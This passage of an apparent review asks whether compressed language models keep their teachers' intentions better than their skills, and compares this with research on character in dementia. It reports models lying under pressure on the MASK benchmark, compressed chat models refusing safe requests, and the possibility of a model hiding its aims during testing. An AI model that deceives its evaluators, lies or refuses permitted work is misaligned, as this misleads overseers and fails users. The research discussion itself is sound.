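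His argument works less well for compressed models, because it relies on the system being capable. A student model with a distorted aim and poor skills would pursue that aim erratically, so its errors would look scattered. Compression can easily produce this mixture. At 2 bits, for example, chat models both refuse safe requests and comply with unsafe ones. The argument also fails for a system that hides its aims during testing. According to the critique, the study largely ignores this possibility, even though a deceptive model could seem friendly but erratic throughout testing.

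Another critic argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure:

- The model noticed something important early in a long task but lost track of it by the time it acted.
- The model never looked for the information that would have warned it, although it could have asked a question or opened a file.
- The model had everything it needed and still chose badly, because it gave the wrong weight to what mattered.

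Only the last of these is clearly a failure of intent. The critic proposes repeating the warning just before the model acts, which should prevent failures of memory, and explicitly giving the model a chance to ask for more information, which should prevent failures of curiosity. Any remaining failures would reflect the model's values. The critic expects few, but hasn't run the test.

The proposal would suit compression well. Suppose a teacher fails 10 tasks in 100 and its compressed student fails 30, so compression added 20 failures. If reminders and a chance to ask questions cut the student's failures to 12 and the teacher's to 4, 8 of those 20 remain. At most, those 8 could be attributed to a change of intent. The true number could be smaller, because the student might also fail to understand the reminders.

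Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, so they can say little about open-ended or hidden goals. They also didn't investigate what causes scattered errors. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They think the second was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could dominate in other settings as models improve.

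A student is trained to match its teacher, so its bias combines its own average departure from the teacher with the teacher's departure from what people want. An experimenter could separate the two by scoring the student against both the teacher's typical answer and the correct one. A student that reproduces its teacher's bad advice every time has lost nothing in distillation, even though its error-incoherence would be 0.

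### Honesty and accuracy

An experimenter has to measure what a weaker model believes to find out whether it has worse intentions or just knows less. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty. Many tests that developers present as honesty tests actually measure accuracy, so a model that knows more appears more honest.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The researchers also give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is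 therefore inaccurate but honest.

The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 cases. In a separate check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels 83.6 per cent of the time.

Across 27 models from five families, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 that they are reversed.) Models trained with less computation tended to be less accurate but more honest. If this pattern held for compression, it would strongly support the claim that intent survives better than competence, since accuracy would fall while honesty stayed the same or improved.

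However, the scoring favours weak models. Ren and colleagues define honesty as the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact can't be counted as lying about it. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often. Suppose two models each lie in 40 per cent of the examples where they have a consistent belief. If the larger model has one in 90 per cent of all examples, it lies in 36 per cent of them and scores 64 per cent for honesty. If the smaller model has one in 60 per cent, it lies in 24 per cent and scores 76 per cent, although it lies at the same rate when it has a belief. The score also counts evasive answers as not lying.

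More capable models may also be better at doing what a prompt demands. Some of the prompts ask a model to write material that would mislead other people, so a model can lie because it is obeying the user. A weak model might stay honest only because it misunderstood the request, much like the agent that spared the trees only until it learned to chop quickly.

The comparison also covers models with different developers and training. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Ren and colleagues think honesty scores depend largely on design decisions and fine-tuning. These results don't show how rounding either model's weights would affect it.

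An experimenter could use the same method to test a model before and after compression, comparing how often each version lied about facts on which both held a consistent belief. The loss of other beliefs would then count against the model's competence without affecting its honesty score. If the compressed version lied more often about facts it still knew, even though it understood the prompts no better than before, that would be much better evidence of damaged intent than a lower refusal rate.

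## The human comparison: moral character in dementia

The Wall Street Journal's *Personal Identity In Our Morals, Not Our Memory* describes Edith, who had Alzheimer's disease for the last five years of her life. By the end she had forgotten almost everything, including her children's names, and had lost her lively intelligence and her love of literature and history. But she was still warm and sweet, and her children felt she was still Edith.

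If a person with dementia can stay kind after forgetting her children's names, kindness may need less capacity than knowledge does. A small student model might then keep its teacher's good intent but lose much of the teacher's skill. If so, character should be among the last things lost in any disease that gradually destroys the brain.

Doctors can check this because such diseases start in different places. Alzheimer's usually begins in and around the hippocampus, and memory for recent events fails first. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Its behavioural variant first changes how people act and feel, while people with the semantic variant begin by losing their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys muscle control.

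### Which changes make someone seem a stranger

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to a patient with Alzheimer's (114 patients), frontotemporal dementia (76) or ALS (58). The respondents rated how much the patient had changed on moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and on traits with little moral content, such as intelligence, curiosity and humour. They also said how much the patient still seemed like the same person.

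| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Daily functioning impaired (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, but frontotemporal dementia did the most damage to the sense that the patient was still the same person. Across all the patients, moral change predicted this loss of identity far better than any other symptom did. With the other symptoms held equal, one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more loss of identity, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss and changes in the less moral traits had no measurable effect.

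The result for memory is less certain among the Alzheimer's patients alone, where the figure was 0.28 for memory loss and between 0.52 and 0.56 for moral change. With only 114 patients, the effect of memory could be due to chance, but it is too large to rule out.

The survey measured how much character matters to relatives, not how well it survives dementia. It may help explain why stories like Edith's are so common. A family that cares most about kindness will feel that a kind patient is still there, however much else has gone. *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* similarly found that carers' sense of continuity didn't correlate with the patient's memory problems. The paper suggests that carers see aggression as more out of character than low mood or forgetfulness.

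The same respondents rated both the patient's morals and identity. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may judge his honesty more harshly, which would strengthen the correlation between the two ratings.

### Crime in different dementias

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the medical records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for behaviour that began during the illness and broke the law or could have led to legal trouble. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people. The table shows the share of patients with such behaviour.

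| Diagnosis | Liljegren and colleagues | Average across studies, Schroeter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frontotemporal, behavioural variant | 37.4% | 52.8% |
| Frontotemporal, semantic variant | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Huntington's disease | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.7% | 12.3% |

The absolute rates depend heavily on how each study defined criminal behaviour and where its data came from, but the order of the diseases is the same in both sources. Among the San Francisco patients, criminal behaviour was the first sign of illness in 14 per cent of those with behavioural-variant dementia and 2 per cent of those with Alzheimer's.

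The types of offence also differed. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's took a pie from a grocery store without paying. The store had earlier told her she could exchange a pie she had returned, and she told the police she had forgotten about this one. On another occasion she filled a trolley for a food bank, found that the store had no collection point, and wheeled the unpaid goods out to take them to one across the street. She seems to have meant well both times.

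A 59-year-old woman with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia kept visiting a stranger's property after being told she would face prosecution. She also enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching it bounce on the road. Patients like her often understand what they are doing, and some can say that it is wrong. Many perform fairly normally on standard tests of memory, and even of planning and self-control.

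These patients are the reverse of Edith, because much of their competence has outlasted their character. They also resemble the chat models that learned to comply with requests they still recognised as harmful.

Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, studied 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses a pathologist had confirmed after death. Criminal behaviour appeared in the records of 42.0 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. Among the patients who offended, 82 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 53 per cent of those with Alzheimer's did so more than once. The researchers knew each diagnosis when they read the records, which could have influenced what they counted.

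The most useful comparison for the analogy is within the frontotemporal group. Of the 44 patients whose main abnormal brain protein was tau, 13.6 per cent had offended, about the same as in Alzheimer's. The rate among the other 75 was 58.7 per cent. Liljegren and colleagues suspect that the location of the damage matters more than the protein. Many of the tau patients had conditions that mainly affect structures along the midline of the brain, including the brainstem. In the other 75, the damage was more concentrated in areas of the cortex that support empathy and control of behaviour.

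### Judging harm and caring about it

Crime is a crude measure of character because most unkind acts are legal. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies of how patients judge moral questions, many of which used versions of the trolley problem. In one version, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most healthy people accept pulling the switch but recoil from pushing the man.

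In one of the reviewed studies, 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people responded to such dilemmas. All three groups still knew the moral rules and could judge impersonal cases like the switch. The frontotemporal patients had trouble with the quick, emotional judgements that cases like the footbridge require. In a smaller study, patients with the behavioural variant were more willing than the others to do harm in person and showed less bodily arousal when they considered it.

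Alzheimer's seems to damage moral reasoning more than moral feeling. In one study, 25 patients did worse than 20 healthy people in an interview about moral problems. The patients' scores were related to their abstract and visuospatial reasoning but not to their behavioural symptoms. But Capitani and colleagues found that Alzheimer's patients usually keep their aversion to harming someone directly. This is close to what the analogy with AI compression predicts, because a patient can lose the ability to work through a dilemma and still not want to hurt anyone.

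However, a patient's choice in a dilemma doesn't reveal the motive behind it. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, asked seven patients to explain their choices. Kindness, altruism and respect for rules mostly guided their decisions, even when they chose to sacrifice someone. Seven patients are too few to overturn the general picture, but they show that someone willing to push the man isn't necessarily callous. In another study, 26 patients with the behavioural variant made the same decisions as healthy people, but 61.5 per cent reported feeling "extremely good" after the hardest ones. Counting only their decisions, like counting only a model's refusals, would have missed this change.

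Empathy researchers try to separate caring about people from understanding them. Carr and Mendez (2018), in *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, combined ten studies and found that patients scored 1.12 standard deviations below healthy people on concern for others. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, the average patient shows less concern than about 87 per cent of healthy people.

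That loss could be a side effect of general mental decline. *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* tested this by showing 37 patients and 30 healthy people scenes of deliberate and accidental harm. The patients' trouble understanding the scenes and judging them morally seemed to depend on other abilities, such as planning, reading emotions and working out what people think. Their lack of concern for the victims did not, so concern can fail on its own, even early in the disease.

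In Alzheimer's, the order seems to be different. In the 2023 study *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis*, informants rated how well patients could see things from another person's point of view. For patients whose main symptom was memory loss, the average rating fell from 21.1 before the illness to 15.4. But their current concern for others didn't differ significantly from that of a comparison group whose members had noticed lapses in their own thinking. Perspective-taking is largely a skill and concern is closer to a motive, so this is some of the best human evidence for the claim. But a study of about 80 people in three groups could easily miss a moderate loss of concern, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

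Generosity is another possible measure of moral character. In *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017) had participants choose how much money to offer an experimenter when giving cost them nothing. The 20 patients with the behavioural variant offered less than the 39 healthy participants did. The 15 patients with Alzheimer's fell in between and didn't differ clearly from either group, so the experiment can't show whether they had become less generous.

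A patient who gives away her savings may be generous, or she may no longer understand what she can afford. *Brain macrostructure correlates of financial altruism in older adults without dementia* (2026) treats an increased tendency to give money to strangers as a possible risk factor for financial exploitation, which could be an early effect of Alzheimer's.

### Personality, trait by trait

Unlike Edith, the first patient Alois Alzheimer described showed paranoia, crying and aggression. *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* recounts that her husband noticed these changes. Researchers often study such changes by asking a spouse or child to rate the patient's personality as it is now and as it was before the illness.

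*Meta-Analysis of Personality Traits in Alzheimer's Disease* found that informants rated patients as less agreeable and less conscientious than healthy people. Patients' self-ratings showed no difference on either trait. Many people with dementia don't recognise their own symptoms, so the informants' ratings are probably more accurate. These ratings count against the strongest form of the analogy, in which Alzheimer's leaves a person's goodness intact.

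But comparing patients with healthy people doesn't show how much any patient has changed. Henriques-Calado (2023), in *Personality traits and disorders in Alzheimer's disease*, compared 44 women who had the disease with 80 who didn't, and also asked informants about the patients' personalities before the illness. Low agreeableness, low openness to experience and high neuroticism were among the traits that best distinguished the groups. Some of the traits that set patients apart predated the illness, so dementia may not have caused the whole gap.

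Conscientiousness is also a poor measure of motive. Someone who forgets appointments and leaves bills unpaid will seem careless to her family even if she is trying as hard as ever. Agreeableness is a better measure, but a frightened or confused person may snap at people she still loves.

Illness can also make people seem kinder. *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum* reports that caregivers rated ALS patients as kinder than before the disease, although their conscientiousness had fallen from very high to normal. The sample was small, and the paper calls its results exploratory. A caregiver's admiration for someone coping with a fatal disease could also raise the kindness rating.

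### Whether patients still value things

A person with dementia could keep a kind manner after losing the values that once motivated it. Philosophers have debated whether people with dementia still have values, mainly because the answer affects how others should care for them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the experiences a person enjoys from her "critical interests", which come from her convictions about what makes a life good. His best-known case is Margo, who has dementia and seems content. Suppose she had earlier left instructions about her medical care that conflict with what she seems to want now. Dworkin thought her carers should follow the instructions, both for her good and out of respect for her autonomy. He believed dementia had left her unable to form new critical interests that could compete with the old ones.

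Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of this argument but disputes the claim that patients can no longer generate critical interests, and questions what Dworkin says about their autonomy. The article opens with a remark by the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria that a man "does not consist of memory alone" but also has feeling, will and moral being.

The dispute is about what valuing requires. If a person has to see her life as a whole to value anything, losing her memory of that life will eventually end her ability to value. According to Oxford University Press's study questions on the article, Jaworska thinks valuing doesn't require seeing one's life as a whole. A patient who can't follow a conversation or say what year it is might snap at a nurse, feel ashamed when she sees the nurse's face, and try to make up for it. She would seem to be holding herself to a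 standard, which is more than having a pleasant temperament, even though she couldn't explain how the standard fits into the story of her life.

If Jaworska is right, a mind can lose its long-term plans and its memory of the past and still care about something. Christiano's act-based agent would need to care in only this limited way, since it acts on its estimate of what its overseer would want now. If Dworkin is right, Edith's sweetness may have been closer to a chat model's habit of opening its replies with an apology, which can persist whether or not any concern motivates it.

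### What carries over to a compressed model

Character often outlasts competence in Alzheimer's disease but often doesn't in behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, although relatives say the two diseases impair daily life to a similar degree. The medical evidence therefore doesn't support the prediction that character outlasts competence in every disease. Capitani and colleagues attribute moral changes to damage in particular brain networks rather than to general mental decline. They think patients with early Alzheimer's keep their aversion to harm because the disease at first largely spares the emotional circuits that produce it.

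This weakens the inference from Edith to a small student model. If a flood ruins the history books on the ground floor of a library and leaves the poetry upstairs dry, the poetry survived because of where it was, and its survival doesn't show that it takes up less shelf space than history. Similarly, Edith's kindness may have lasted because her disease reached it late, whether it needed many neurons or few.

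Quantization rounds nearly all of a model's weights, so it leaves no large part untouched, whereas Alzheimer's spares some parts of the brain. Pruning is somewhat more like a disease, because the rule that chooses which weights to delete may damage one ability more than another. But we can't predict which weights the rule will spare from which parts of the brain Alzheimer's spares, and different kinds of damage can have very different effects on the same disposition. Distillation resembles dementia even less, because the student is a separate network, more like a child raised by a kind parent than like that parent in old age.

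Human studies also have trouble establishing what a patient was like before the disease. Relatives rate the patient's earlier character from memory, often after years of strain, and patients may not notice that they have changed. Engineers who compress a model, by contrast, can keep the original and give both versions the same test.

In both people with dementia and compressed models, it is hard to tell a good motive from an inability to act on a bad one. Schroeter and colleagues discuss Finnish police registers showing that people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's offended more than the general population in the years before their diagnosis. Afterwards they offended no more than other people, and in most groups less. Some probably stopped driving, and others may have been supervised more closely or become less capable. The diagnosis is unlikely to have improved their characters.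 *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* notes that people in the late stages of Alzheimer's often can't carry out any coordinated crime. Their good conduct, like a badly damaged model's, may show only a lack of ability.

Even where human kindness survives, it may have support that a model's good behaviour lacks. People's reluctance to hurt each other comes from emotional and bodily responses as well as reasoning. Some of these responses probably evolved alongside parental care, long before language, and each person has decades of practice with them. If several systems can each restrain a person, losing one may do little harm. A language model has no comparable history, and its safety training usually comes late and is relatively brief.

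The contrast isn't complete, since language models learn something about helpful people from their training text before any safety training. Brain damage can also change human character. The woman who threw rubbish from her car had the same evolutionary inheritance as Edith and a lifetime of practice, yet about two years of disease in the wrong part of her brain changed how she behaved.
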